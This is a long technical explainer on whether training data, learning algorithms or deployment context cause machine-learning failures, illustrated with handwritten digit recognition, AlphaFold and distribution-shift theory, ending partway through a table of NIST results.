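# Data and deployment context versus algorithms as bottlenecks for machine learning

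## What counts as algorithm, training data and deployment context

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. The program, called a model, tends to work well on inputs that resemble its examples and can fail badly on others. People can respond to such a failure by changing the procedure that turned the examples into a model (the algorithm), the examples themselves (the training data), or the conditions in which the model works (the deployment context). Researchers disagree about which of these most often causes failures and which most often holds back progress. Collecting data, redesigning an algorithm and changing an office's routine cost very different amounts, so the answer affects where money and time should go.

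Suppose an engineer trains a digit reader on forms from a group of office staff, nearly all of whom write the numeral seven without a bar. The reader is then used on forms from other people, some of whom draw a short bar through the stem, as many Europeans do. It misreads several of these crossed sevens as other digits. This kind of difference in handwriting occurs in real data. Grother (1993) noted in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases* that crossed sevens were far more common in one of two collections of American handwriting than in the other.

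One can blame the data, since the training forms held almost no crossed sevens and a few hundred more might have cured the fault. One can also blame the algorithm, since a different method might have made better use of the few that were there. Grother points out that a multilayer perceptron, a neural network that adjusts one set of weights to suit all the examples, represents rare patterns such as crossed sevens only weakly. A nearest-neighbour method is less prone to this weakness because it stores the examples and gives a new image the most common label among the stored images most like it.

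One can also blame the conditions of use. The form could have shown people how to write a seven, or a clerk could have checked the doubtful digits. The program could also have received more information, such as the neighbouring digits. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, gives the example of a five-digit number whose last digit could be a 5 or a 9. If the same person's clear 9 in the middle of the number looks different, the last digit is probably a 5. A program that sees each digit alone cannot make that inference, however well it is trained.

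All of these descriptions can be true of the same error, since each identifies something that somebody could have changed, but none of them establishes who was at fault. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025), a philosophical paper on biased computer systems, distinguishes where a fault is located from who is responsible for it, since a fault can be in the dataset whether or not the people who gathered the data were careless.

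### The three components

The learning algorithm is the architecture, training objective and optimisation procedure that turn training data into a model. The architecture is the form of the calculation from input to output, for instance the number and arrangement of a neural network's layers. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, usually some measure of error. The optimisation procedure is the method for adjusting the model's weights to reduce that quantity.

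Stinson observes that critics of algorithms use the word "algorithm" for a whole computational system in its social setting, while those who dismiss the critics often mean only some mathematics, which is one reason the two groups talk past each other. From here on, this report uses the narrower sense. A school board's system for grading pupils is therefore not a learning algorithm, though it may contain a model that a learning algorithm produced.

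Most comparisons take plain training as their starting point. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation. Given N examples, each an input x with its correct output y, the procedure looks for the model f with the smallest average error,

(1/N) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(x_N), y_N)],

where ℓ measures how wrong one answer is. Every example counts equally, and the procedure pools them without asking where each came from. What the user wants is a small average error on future inputs. As Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain, minimising the first average is a good way to get the second when training examples and future inputs come from the same source, and may fail severely when they do not.

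Many rules fit any finite set of examples equally well. One rule might label a shape a seven if it has a top stroke and a slanting stem, while another might also require that nothing cross the stem. If no training image shows a crossed stem, the two rules give the same labels on all of them. An algorithm's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make it favor one such rule over the others. Every learning algorithm has one, whether or not its designer chose it. An inductive bias that suits the problem usually improves sample efficiency, which means that the algorithm needs fewer examples to reach a given accuracy.

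Training data are the examples and labels a model learns from. The term also covers how people selected, measured and cleaned them. Coverage is the extent to which these data include the kinds of input the model will receive in use. It differs from quantity because adding ten thousand more uncrossed sevens to the digit reader's training set would not improve its coverage of crossed sevens.

Collecting more data of the same kind fixes some problems in the data, but not biased labels. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical colleagues whose models perform poorly for women, and who each respond by collecting more examples of women. The first model detects heart attacks, and it improves because the original hospital records contained too few female patients with heart attacks. The second model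 rates job applicants, and it does not change. Its labels are human ratings that already disfavour women, and more ratings from the same source repeat the pattern.

The deployment context covers who or what produces the inputs, which information reaches the model, and what people or machines do with its output. Suresh and Guttag stress that the population a model serves may not resemble the sample its developers had. The same model does less harm in a mail-sorting office that checks its output against a list of valid postal codes than in one that does not. Wagstaff counts 37,988 American codes in use out of 100,000 possible five-digit numbers, so an office with the list can catch any reading that is not a real code and send the envelope to a person. It will still miss a misreading that happens to be another valid code.

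### What a handwriting recogniser takes in and returns

A model that recognises isolated digits receives a small image as a grid of numbers, each giving the darkness of one point. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the grid is 28 by 28. The model gives each digit from 0 to 9 a score, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. Training consists of showing the model images with their correct digits and adjusting its weights to reduce the error.

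Reading running text is harder because the output is a string of unknown length. *Handwritten Text Recognition* (Garrido-Munoz, Rios-Vila and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2025) orders the tasks by the number of reading directions. A word or a line has one direction. A paragraph adds a second, from one line to the next, and a document with columns, images or tables adds a third that may differ between manuscripts.

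The information available to a handwriting recogniser also varies. An offline recogniser works from an image of finished writing, while an online recogniser uses a digital pen's record of the tip's movement and often its pressure and tilt. This record shows, for example, that the bar of a crossed seven is a separate stroke made after the others. Software can turn a pen recording into an image, but the image does not preserve the order of the strokes. The choice of scanner or pen is therefore part of the deployment context, and it determines what information any algorithm can use.

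In mathematical terms the recogniser looks for the text y that is most probable given the image x. Bayes' theorem turns this into a search for the y that maximises

P(x | y) × P(y).

P(x | y) measures how well the text y explains the marks x on the paper, and P(y) measures how plausible the text was before anyone looked at the marks. A language model can supply P(y) because it assigns a probability to every string of characters. If a scrawl could be "clear" or "dear", the marks may not be enough to tell which it is, but the surrounding words often are. A lexicon is stricter because it limits the search to a fixed list of permitted answers.

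### Cases on the border

Attaching a language model to a recogniser can add to all three components. The rule for combining the two probabilities is part of the learning algorithm's design. The text used to estimate P(y) is training data, even though it contains no handwriting. A list of the postal codes in use today is information from the deployment context, and the office can replace it without retraining anything. A fair comparison has to state which of these an experiment added.

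Data augmentation means training on altered copies of existing examples, such as digits tilted by a few degrees. An engineer who suspected that a model would misread crossed sevens could write a program to draw bars through some of the sevens in the training images. The model would then train on crossed sevens, though nobody had collected new handwriting. The engineer would have added the belief that a barred seven is still a seven. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) treats augmentation as a way to put knowledge of the subject into a model. It makes sense to count augmentation as part of the algorithm, because two teams with the same archive could augment it differently, and to count the recorded examples as data.

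Data filtering discards examples, such as smudged images or doubtful labels. It belongs with the training data because, although it adds no observations, it directly changes coverage by determining which recorded cases reach the model. A filter that removes "untidy" digits can also remove sevens written with a crossbar, which then look as if they had never been collected.

Pretraining is a first round of training on a large and often more general collection, before a second round on the task itself. The resulting file of weights carries information from the first-round examples, so it isn't simply part of the architecture. If one team starts from a pretrained model and another from random weights, and both then train on the same thousand digits, they have still used different training data. A difference in their results is therefore weak evidence about their architectures.

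### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training examples and the process that produces the inputs in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as any change in the joint probability P(x, y), that is, in how often each input occurs together with each correct output. This joint probability splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

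In the standard kinds of shift, either one factor changes while the other stays the same, or the relation between input and output changes. Sinha and colleagues give the usual names.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. With the crossed seven, for example, barred shapes become more common, but a barred shape that meant seven before still means seven. A model can still fail because it never learned the correct label for shapes that used to be rare.

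In label shift, the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before. For example, Wagstaff notes that the most common digits in MNIST's test set are 1, 2, 7 and 9, whereas in American postal codes they are 0, 3, 4 and 5. Someone who knows the new frequencies can correct for them without retraining by multiplying each class's probability by its new frequency, dividing by its old one, and rescaling the results so they add up to one. In a hypothetical case, a model trained on equal numbers of 4s and 9s assigns an unclear digit a 60 per cent probability of being a 9 and a 40 per cent probability of being a 4. If 4s are twice as common as 9s in the new setting, the relative weights become 0.6 for 9 and 0.8 for 4, so 4 is now the more likely answer, with a probability of about 57 per cent. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift or global drift.

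Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, so that the same input should get a different label. *Kannada-MNIST* (2019), which presents a dataset of digits in the script of Kannada, a language of southern India, notes that the Kannada signs for 3 and 7 look much like the Western 2. A model trained on Western digits would have learned the wrong label for these signs, and training it on more Western 2s would only reinforce the error. *Shift Happens* uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which the frequencies of either the inputs or the classes stay fixed.

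A change of writers can involve several kinds of shift. People often cross their sevens because they write the numeral one with a long upstroke, which an American may mistake for an uncrossed seven. Switching to these writers changes only how often the barred shape appears, but it changes both the frequency and the likely meaning of the hooked shape without a bar.

Covariate shift and label shift can be hard to tell apart. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish them. Suppose an office receives unlabeled images of handwritten digits and finds more plain vertical strokes than the training set contained. Its customers may be writing more ones (label shift), which makes an ambiguous stroke more likely to be a one than before. Or upright strokes may have become more common while each shape still means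 what it did (covariate shift), which leaves the odds for an ambiguous stroke unchanged. The images fit both explanations, so someone has to find out which digits the writers meant.

An individual input can be called out-of-distribution if it is of a kind that was absent or rare in the training data. This is a working definition, as Sinha and colleagues say that no precise one is generally agreed. Such an input can appear without any distribution shift. If one writer in a thousand crosses a seven both in training and in use, the process that generates the data is the same, but the model may still misread that writer's sevens. At the other extreme, Yu and colleagues observe that no model can generalise to a setting that bears no resemblance to its training data. Anyone who blames an algorithm for an error therefore has to say what in the data a better algorithm could have used.

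### What a protein structure predictor does

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of its function depends on that shape. Biologists can write the chain as a sequence of letters, one for each amino acid. This sequence is easier to obtain than the shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that determining a single structure takes months to years, and that roughly 100,000 distinct proteins have known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. Structure predictors learn from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures.

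A predictor such as AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues built at DeepMind, starts from a protein's sequence. Software searches databases for the sequences of the protein's evolutionary relatives and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. Each row is one protein, and each column is one position in the chain.

The columns can indicate the protein's shape. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one may spoil the fit unless a matching mutation occurs at the other. For example, position 12 might usually carry a positive charge and position 57 a negative one, but in relatives where position 12 is negative, position 57 is positive. Such correlated mutations, called coevolution, suggest that the two positions lie close together even if more than forty amino acids separate them along the chain. The correlations can mislead, because relatives also resemble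 one another through common descent.

According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, an overview of the field, the first AlphaFold used the alignment to predict distances between amino acids and then adjusted a structure to fit them. AlphaFold 2 predicts coordinates directly. One part of the network, the Evoformer, repeatedly passes information between the alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of positions. The structure module then turns the result into a position and orientation for each amino acid, and finally into coordinates for all atoms except hydrogen. The network feeds its output back through itself several times and also estimates how reliable its prediction is at each position.

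The Evoformer's design contains a clear case of inductive bias. In any real object, the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair in its table using the other pairs that form triangles with it, which favours sets of relations that could belong to a single solid shape.

Self-distillation and the alignment are more complicated borderline cases. In self-distillation, Jumper and colleagues used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept only the high-confidence predictions, and trained the same architecture again from scratch on a mixture of these and PDB structures. The sequences were additional data, but their "labels" came from a model rather than a laboratory. The alignment is an input at the time of use, so the model receives less information about a protein with few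 known relatives, and a poor prediction for that protein may be due as much to the deployment context as to training.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of only the protein's atoms. It does not explicitly predict a bound zinc ion, for example, even where the protein has a site for one. A co-folding model predicts the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it. The user supplies the protein's sequence and a description of the binding partner, which may be a candidate drug, and receives coordinates for both.

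### The dispute, and a fourth input

The data-side view is that models mostly reproduce what their examples contain. In 2020 a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, blamed a training set made up mainly of white faces. He wrote that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African, a remark that Stinson quotes and disputes. The algorithm-side view is that what a model learns from its examples depends on its design. Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argues that some design choices are better than others, and that changing them can be less burdensome than comprehensive data collection. Others hold that the question has no general answer, because it depends on what the people in charge can change and what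 each change would require. These positions conflict less than they seem to. LeCun was predicting the outcome of a substitution test, which changes the algorithm, the data or the context and keeps the other two fixed. He imagined changing the data, while Hooker's argument concerns changing the algorithm, and for a given failure both changes might work.

Compute, the processing power available for training and running a model, is a fourth input, and it can limit the others. The original NIST digit images measured 128 by 128 points. LeCun and the other makers of MNIST reduced them to 28 by 28, which cut each digit from 16,384 numbers to 784. They probably did this because of the computers of the time, as Wagstaff suggests. The shortage of compute thus limited the detail in the data that later researchers got from MNIST.

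For a whole field, the corresponding question is which input to progress is the bottleneck. The input could be data, algorithms, compute or access to the setting of use, and the bottleneck is the one whose increase would bring the most improvement for the resources spent. The bottleneck can change. For example, adding the first hundred crossed sevens to a digit reader's training data may improve it more than any other use of the same resources, while adding another thousand after the first nine thousand may help little for the effort.

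## How to test which of the three caused a failure

A substitution test checks a claim about what caused a failure by changing the suspected component. If someone says that narrow training data caused a digit reader's errors, an engineer can broaden the data, keep the algorithm and conditions of use the same, and count how many errors disappear. The test needs some preparation because several common mistakes lead engineers to credit the wrong component.

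### The procedure

The engineer first collects test images from the office where the reader failed, with labels from people who know what the writers meant. She keeps this test set fixed, because if the images changed between two measurements, a lower error could simply mean that the new images were easier. She also measures the error on held-out images, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. If that error is just as high, unfamiliar handwriting is not the main problem.

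The test images have to be new to every model in the comparison. Suppose a contractor scanned some forms twice, and one copy went into the training data and the other into the test set. A nearest-neighbour classifier will find the training copy and repeat its label, so its measured error will be lower than its error on new forms. Near-duplicates, such as two sevens that one person wrote on the same afternoon, have a similar effect and are harder to notice. The engineer can find the closest training image for each test image and inspect the closest pairs by eye. Dividing the data by writer is safer still, because nobody's handwriting then appears in both sets. She has to repeat the check for each new training set, since a broader collection is more likely to include some of the test forms.

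In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained a model to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In one test, they used photographs from a type of camera that had not been used for any of the training images.

To test the training data, the engineer trains the same algorithm on a broader collection. Both collections should hold the same number of images, because otherwise a gain could come from quantity instead of coverage. To test the algorithm, she trains a different one on the original images and tunes both with equal effort. Both algorithms should start from random weights, or both from pretraining on the same collection.

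The deployment context is harder to test, because changing the conditions of use often changes the inputs and therefore the frozen test set. If the scanner is the suspected cause, scanning the same forms with the old scanner and a new one gives two versions of every digit. D'Amour and colleagues use the term contrastive evaluation for matched comparisons like this, which alter an input in one specified way and check whether the model's output changes when it should not. Some changes, such as checking the output against a list of valid postal codes, affect neither the images nor the model.

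Sometimes the context lacks a piece of information. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated several environments in which an outcome depended on a recorded variable and a hidden one, and the hidden variable's average differed between environments. Within each environment the outcome rose with the recorded variable, but a line fitted to the pooled data sloped downward. Several algorithms designed for distribution shift made a similar mistake, but predictions improved when the researchers added another variable that carried information about the hidden one. An engineer who tries this has to record the extra variable both in the training data and in deployment.

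In the last step, the engineer measures the error of every combination of the changes on the same test set. There are eight combinations, because each of the three components has two versions.

### Dividing the credit

In this invented example, the engineer keeps the context fixed, leaving four combinations of data and algorithm. The narrow data come from one group of office staff, and the broad data come from many kinds of writers. The table gives the error rates on the frozen test set.

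| | Narrow data | Broad data |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 12% | 5% |
| New algorithm | 9% | 4% |

Together the two changes reduce the error from 12 to 4 per cent, a gain of 8 points. If the engineer changes the data first, the error falls from 12 to 5, so the data account for 7 points and the algorithm for 1. If she changes the algorithm first, it accounts for 3 points (12 to 9) and the data for 5 (9 to 4). Neither order is more correct for the digit reader. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages the credit over all possible orders. The data are credited with (7 + 5)/2 = 6 points and the algorithm with (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

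The order matters because the two changes partly repair the same errors. Assume that neither change introduces new errors, and that together they repair only errors that at least one of them would repair alone. Out of every 100 test images, the broad data fix 7 errors and the new algorithm fixes 3, but both together fix only 8, so 2 of the errors must be ones that either change would fix alone. Of the other errors, 5 need the broad data, 1 needs the new algorithm, and 4 remain even with both changes. The 2 shared errors have no single cause. The Shapley value splits credit for them evenly between the two changes, but this is a convention, and the split adds no information about the images.

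Two changes can also depend on each other. If only the new algorithm can make use of the broad data, for example, the error might stay at 12 per cent after either change alone and fall to 4 after both. The Shapley value would then assign 4 points to each change, although neither reduces the error by itself. An engineer who can make only one change should therefore ignore the averages and look at how much each change alone would improve her current system. In the table, the gain is 7 points for the data and 3 for the algorithm, and she has to weigh these gains against the cost of each change.

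The results also depend on which substitutes she tried. If one new algorithm gains 3 points, another might still gain 6, and testing one broader collection does not show how much the best possible collection would help.

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a failure that can be attributed to both the data and the algorithm. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and added a "background colour" that usually matched the correct group in training and never matched it in the test. The more closely the colour followed the group in training, the less accurate the classifier became on the test. The failure can be attributed to the algorithm because the features it received from the digit's shape were enough to separate the training images perfectly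 without the colour. It can also be attributed to the data, because the paper traces it to two kinds of skew that the colour introduced into the training set, and shows that in simple tasks of this type the same kind of classifier does not rely on the colour when both skews are absent. Either removing the skews or using an algorithm that ignored the colour would therefore have prevented the failure.

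Shapley values can also divide a drop in performance among several shifts in the data when the model stays the same. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, start with a trained model that performs worse in a new setting than in the old one. They split the process that generates the data into parts, such as how often each digit occurs and how people draw it. They then reweight the old examples to estimate the model's performance when only some of these parts have changed, so they don't need a new dataset for every combination. If crossed sevens are more common in the new setting, the method can give more weight to those in the old data, but the old data must contain some.

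Zhang and colleagues also show that performance figures alone are not enough to divide a change in performance among its causes. Suppose a model predicts y as half of x. In one case, y causes x, and the average of y moves from 0 to 2. In another, x causes y, and the average of x moves from 0 to 2. The model's average squared error rises by exactly 1 in both cases, even though a different shift is responsible. The analyst therefore has to know which variable causes the other before starting the calculation. Work of this kind is fairly new. *ShapShift* (2026), which uses Shapley values to explain changes in a model's predictions, describes the effects of distribution shift as historically under-explored but attracting more attention.

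### A limit on the error after a shift

A substitution test needs labelled examples from the place of use and several rounds of training. Learning theory offers a rougher guide that relies mostly on unlabelled examples. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered tasks with two possible labels, such as "seven" and "not a seven". They called the setting that supplies the training data the source (S) and the setting of use the target (T). If h is any rule from the set H of rules that the algorithm can choose, then

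error of h on T ≤ error of h on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The error on S is the ordinary error rate on inputs like the training examples.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much source and target inputs differ, as far as the rules in H can detect. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares for any pair. If two rules disagree on 1 per cent of the old images and 6 per cent of the new ones, and no pair has a larger gap, half the divergence is 5 percentage points. Crossed sevens can produce such a gap, because a rule that allows a bar through the stem and a rule that doesn't disagree only on barred sevens.

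The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on the two settings that any single rule in H achieves. It is small for crossed sevens if H contains a rule that classifies sevens correctly with and without the bar. It is large under concept shift, as with the Kannada signs that resemble a Western 2, because no rule can label such shapes correctly in both settings.

The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. On target inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on target inputs at most ½ d more often than on source inputs. On source inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its error on S plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of h*'s source and target errors. In a hypothetical case with a source error of 2 per cent, a half-divergence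 of 5 points and a λ of 1 point, the target error cannot exceed 8 per cent.

The engineer can estimate the divergence without labels by training a second classifier to tell whether an unlabelled image came from the training collection or the office. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance, and 2, the maximum, if it separates the two sets perfectly. This estimate is a lower bound on the divergence in the formula, so the true limit may be worse than the calculated one. The full theorem also has a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

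The terms of the bound do not correspond one-to-one to data, algorithm and context. Broader training data reduce the divergence by bringing the source closer to the target. But H, which is part of the algorithm's design, affects every term. A smaller H leaves fewer ways for rules to disagree, which can reduce the divergence, but it may exclude the only rule that works in both settings, which raises λ. Context also affects λ, because no rule can distinguish two cases if the model never receives the information that separates them. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a related bound that is easier to use for diagnosis because it has separate terms for the best error that any available rule could reach, the error added by learning from a limited sample, a change in the relation between input and label, and a change in the inputs.

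Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their bound has practical limits. Estimating λ requires labels from the target, and someone with enough of those could train on them directly. The bound is also too loose to forecast error rates. They tested the theory on Amazon reviews of five types of product, using a classifier that judged whether a review was positive. With book or DVD reviews as the source and clothing reviews as the target, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, although random guessing between two labels is wrong only half the time. The estimates were still useful for comparing sources, since training on more distant types of product led to higher errors on the clothing reviews.

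An extension of the bound covers training on a mixture of source and target examples. With values close to those of the review experiment, it implies that once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, it is best to ignore the source data, however plentiful. The exact figure comes from a loose bound and should not guide a budget, but the reason behind it is more general. Source examples that differ from the target introduce an error that more examples of the same kind do not remove.

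### Why every algorithm needs an assumption

Suppose the office starts to receive forms with a mark that appears on none of the training forms, and the writers could mean either a one or a seven by it. The training images, their labels and the unlabelled images that arrive at the office would be the same in both cases. An algorithm that works only from these cannot tell which meaning is correct, so any answer it gives will be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

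Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved this argument formally in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In their simplest construction, training inputs and new inputs alternate along a line. The training inputs all have the label 0, while the new inputs all have the label 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Any rule's error rates on the new inputs in the two worlds add up to 100 per cent, so in at least one world the rule is wrong at least half the time. A larger training sample does not help, because it contains none of the new inputs. For any algorithm, randomised or not, and any sample size, there is a world in which the algorithm has at least a 50 per cent chance of an error rate of 50 per cent or higher.

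The construction satisfies two conditions that people often expect to be enough. The divergence is tiny, because the odd and even points lie so close together that simple rules barely distinguish the two groups. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both groups, so the labels cannot contradict each other and the relation between input and label stays the same. But λ is not small, meaning that no available rule works well in both settings. A second construction shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either if the divergence is large. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, even for plain training and without covariate shift.

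The same paper shows that a sensible algorithm can help or do harm depending on the true labels in deployment. In its example, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the training labels are 1 up to 0.7, 0 from there to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The algorithm must choose a single cut-off and predict 1 below it and 0 above it. Plain training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which misclassifies only the inputs above 0.9. In deployment, however, every input is above 0.9. A reweighting algorithm gives more weight to the training examples in that range, so it predicts 1 there. If the true labels in deployment are still 1, reweighting is always right and plain training is always wrong. If the labels have changed to 0, the results are reversed. The unlabelled inputs are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which one holds.

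These results limit what we can conclude when a new algorithm succeeds where the old one failed. If the new algorithm reads an unfamiliar mark correctly, some assumption built into it happened to fit, and the same assumption would have failed if the mark had a different label. Better algorithms may still help in practice, because the proofs concern worst cases and most handwriting is not designed to mislead the reader. The proofs also apply only when the algorithm has no labelled examples from the place of use, so a clerk who labels some of the new marks can remove the ambiguity. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In some settings, though, most of these can be unlabelled examples from the place of use, which are often much easier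 to obtain.

### When the data leave the outcome open

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the training data fully determines what a model learns. They trained the same algorithm many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance choices in training such as the starting weights. If the data determined everything, the models would all fail in the same way. The researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. Such models may behave differently after a shift, and their held-out scores give no reason to prefer one of them.

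A simplified model of an epidemic shows how this happens. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. A β of 0.4 with a D of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.3 with a D of 10. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well but predict different epidemics later on. D'Amour and colleagues show two such fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. The program returns one or the other depending on the value at which it starts its search. Either medical data on how long patients stay infectious or an algorithm with that knowledge built in would distinguish between the two fits.

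In a larger experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on a standard collection of photographs called ImageNet. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, which had been pretrained on another collection of about 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy on ordinary test photographs, altered versions of them, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The standard deviation between copies is in brackets.

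| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varies more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, so the training data did not determine how accurate a copy would be on pixelated images. But average accuracy also fell by 56 points, far more than the standard deviation of 2.4 points between copies, so most of this failure is common to every seed. A different algorithm might still have avoided it, since changing the seed produces only a few of the models that would fit the data.

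The difference between the two columns doesn't prove what larger datasets can do either. BiT has both a different architecture and more training data than ResNet-50, so the comparison changes both factors at once. Dividing the 36-point gain on pixelated images between them requires measuring the two combinations missing from the engineer's table, which are ResNet-50 trained on the larger dataset and BiT's architecture trained on the smaller one.

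Underspecification was clearer in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the model BERT and adapted each one 20 times to judge whether two sentences had similar meanings. The adapted models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test, but they differed much more in how strongly they linked professions to gender. The correlation between a model's associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a user could not have detected this difference from the standard test scores.

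Training the same model several times can help diagnose a failure. If the copies vary widely, the training data are compatible with a better model, and changing the algorithm to favour that model may work without new examples. If the copies all fail in the same way, the cause may be what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, in which the most accurate rule for the training data is the wrong one for deployment. They cite a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks improved accuracy on the training photographs, but patients whom no doctor has examined would not have them. Adding more photographs of the same kind would only reinforce the model's reliance on the marks.

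The engineer should therefore train each combination in her table several times. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, which is more than the gain from her new algorithm. If she averages ten runs of each combination, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 1.1 points.

### What human readers prove

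People often cope easily with changes that make a model fail. Most adults, for example, can read a crossed seven even if they have seldom seen one. D'Amour and colleagues note that image classifiers break down under shifts that humans do not find challenging. Some people conclude from such cases that the data were sufficient and the learning algorithm was at fault.

The comparison does show that the task is possible. If a person can read the digit from the same image, the image contains enough information, and some rule can classify both the old handwriting and the new. For a fair comparison, the person should get only the model's input, which is one small digit without its neighbours or any hint that it belongs to a postal code. Otherwise the person also has a better deployment context.

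A person's ability to read a digit that the model misreads does not show that any algorithm could have learned the rule from the model's training data. An adult has seen decades of handwriting in many styles, has used pens, and knows that a stray bar rarely turns one digit into another, and all of that experience is training data too. The human reader therefore belongs in the cell of the engineer's table that combines the new algorithm with the broad data, so we cannot attribute the gap between person and model to the algorithm alone.

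Human success does not contradict the impossibility proofs either. In their paper on those proofs, Ben-David and colleagues note that people and animals clearly adapt to new settings, and attribute this to similarities between the settings. People should also fail where the similarity is misleading. For example, a reader who knows only Western digits would probably read the Kannada signs for 3 and 7 as untidy twos.

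A fairer test would give a model comparable experience before the task, or use a task in which an adult's experience is less useful. Learning a character of an unfamiliar alphabet from a single example is closer to such a task, although adults still know about pens and strokes. Some of what people bring to the task may also be inherited, which would make it more like an inductive bias than data. Inherited and learned contributions are hard to separate because nobody can raise a person without experience. If a model with similar experience still needed many more examples than a person, that would be much better evidence against its learning algorithm.

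## Changing the training data and keeping the algorithm: handwritten digits

In 1992 the US Census Bureau wanted to know how well machines could read the handwriting on census forms. With the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it invited companies and universities to run their recognisers on the same set of isolated characters. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992) reports that 26 organisations returned results from more than 45 systems.

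NIST supplied two collections. Special Database 3 (SD3), which participants could use for training, came from forms that 2,100 permanent Census field workers filled in. Test Data 1 (TD1) came from 500 high school students, who filled in the forms as a short class exercise. Wilkinson and colleagues suspect that the field workers were more motivated, since another 1,300 field workers never returned the form, whereas the students had no choice.

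Systems trained only on SD3 generally made more errors on TD1 than systems trained on SD3 and other digits. This alone is weak evidence, because the systems also used different algorithms. Kodak provided a cleaner comparison by entering two versions of one system that differed only in their training data. Adding crossed sevens to the second version's training data lowered the error rate on the students' digits from 4.7 to 4.1 per cent. If a tenth of the test digits were sevens and the whole improvement came from them, the added examples corrected between six and seven of every hundred sevens. The German company AEG trained its system on SD3 for the conference and on its own collection afterwards, which lowered its error rate from 3.4 to 2.9 per cent.

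Changing the algorithm helped too. After the conference, NIST reduced the error rate of one of its own recognisers from 7.7 to 5.0 per cent by changing its method. The conference results therefore do not show how much of the trouble with TD1 came from SD3.

### Four combinations of writers

Grother, who worked at NIST, investigated this by using the same classifier and changing the writers. He took 500 writers from each collection and divided each group into ten blocks of 50. For tests within a collection, he trained on 450 writers and tested on the remaining 50, repeating this until he had tested every block. For tests across collections, he trained on a fixed set of 450 writers from one collection and tested on all ten blocks of the other. No writer's digits appeared in both the training and test sets.

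The classifier was related to the nearest-neighbour method. It first reduced each image from 1,024 pixels to 48 numbers, each measuring how strongly the image showed one common pattern of variation. It then gave every training example a weight that decreased with distance from the new image, added up the weights for each label, and chose the label with the largest total.

The table gives the average error rates, with the standard deviation between blocks in brackets.

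| | Tested on staff (SD3) | Tested on students (TD1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on staff (SD3) | 1.7% (0.3) | 6.8% (0.4) |
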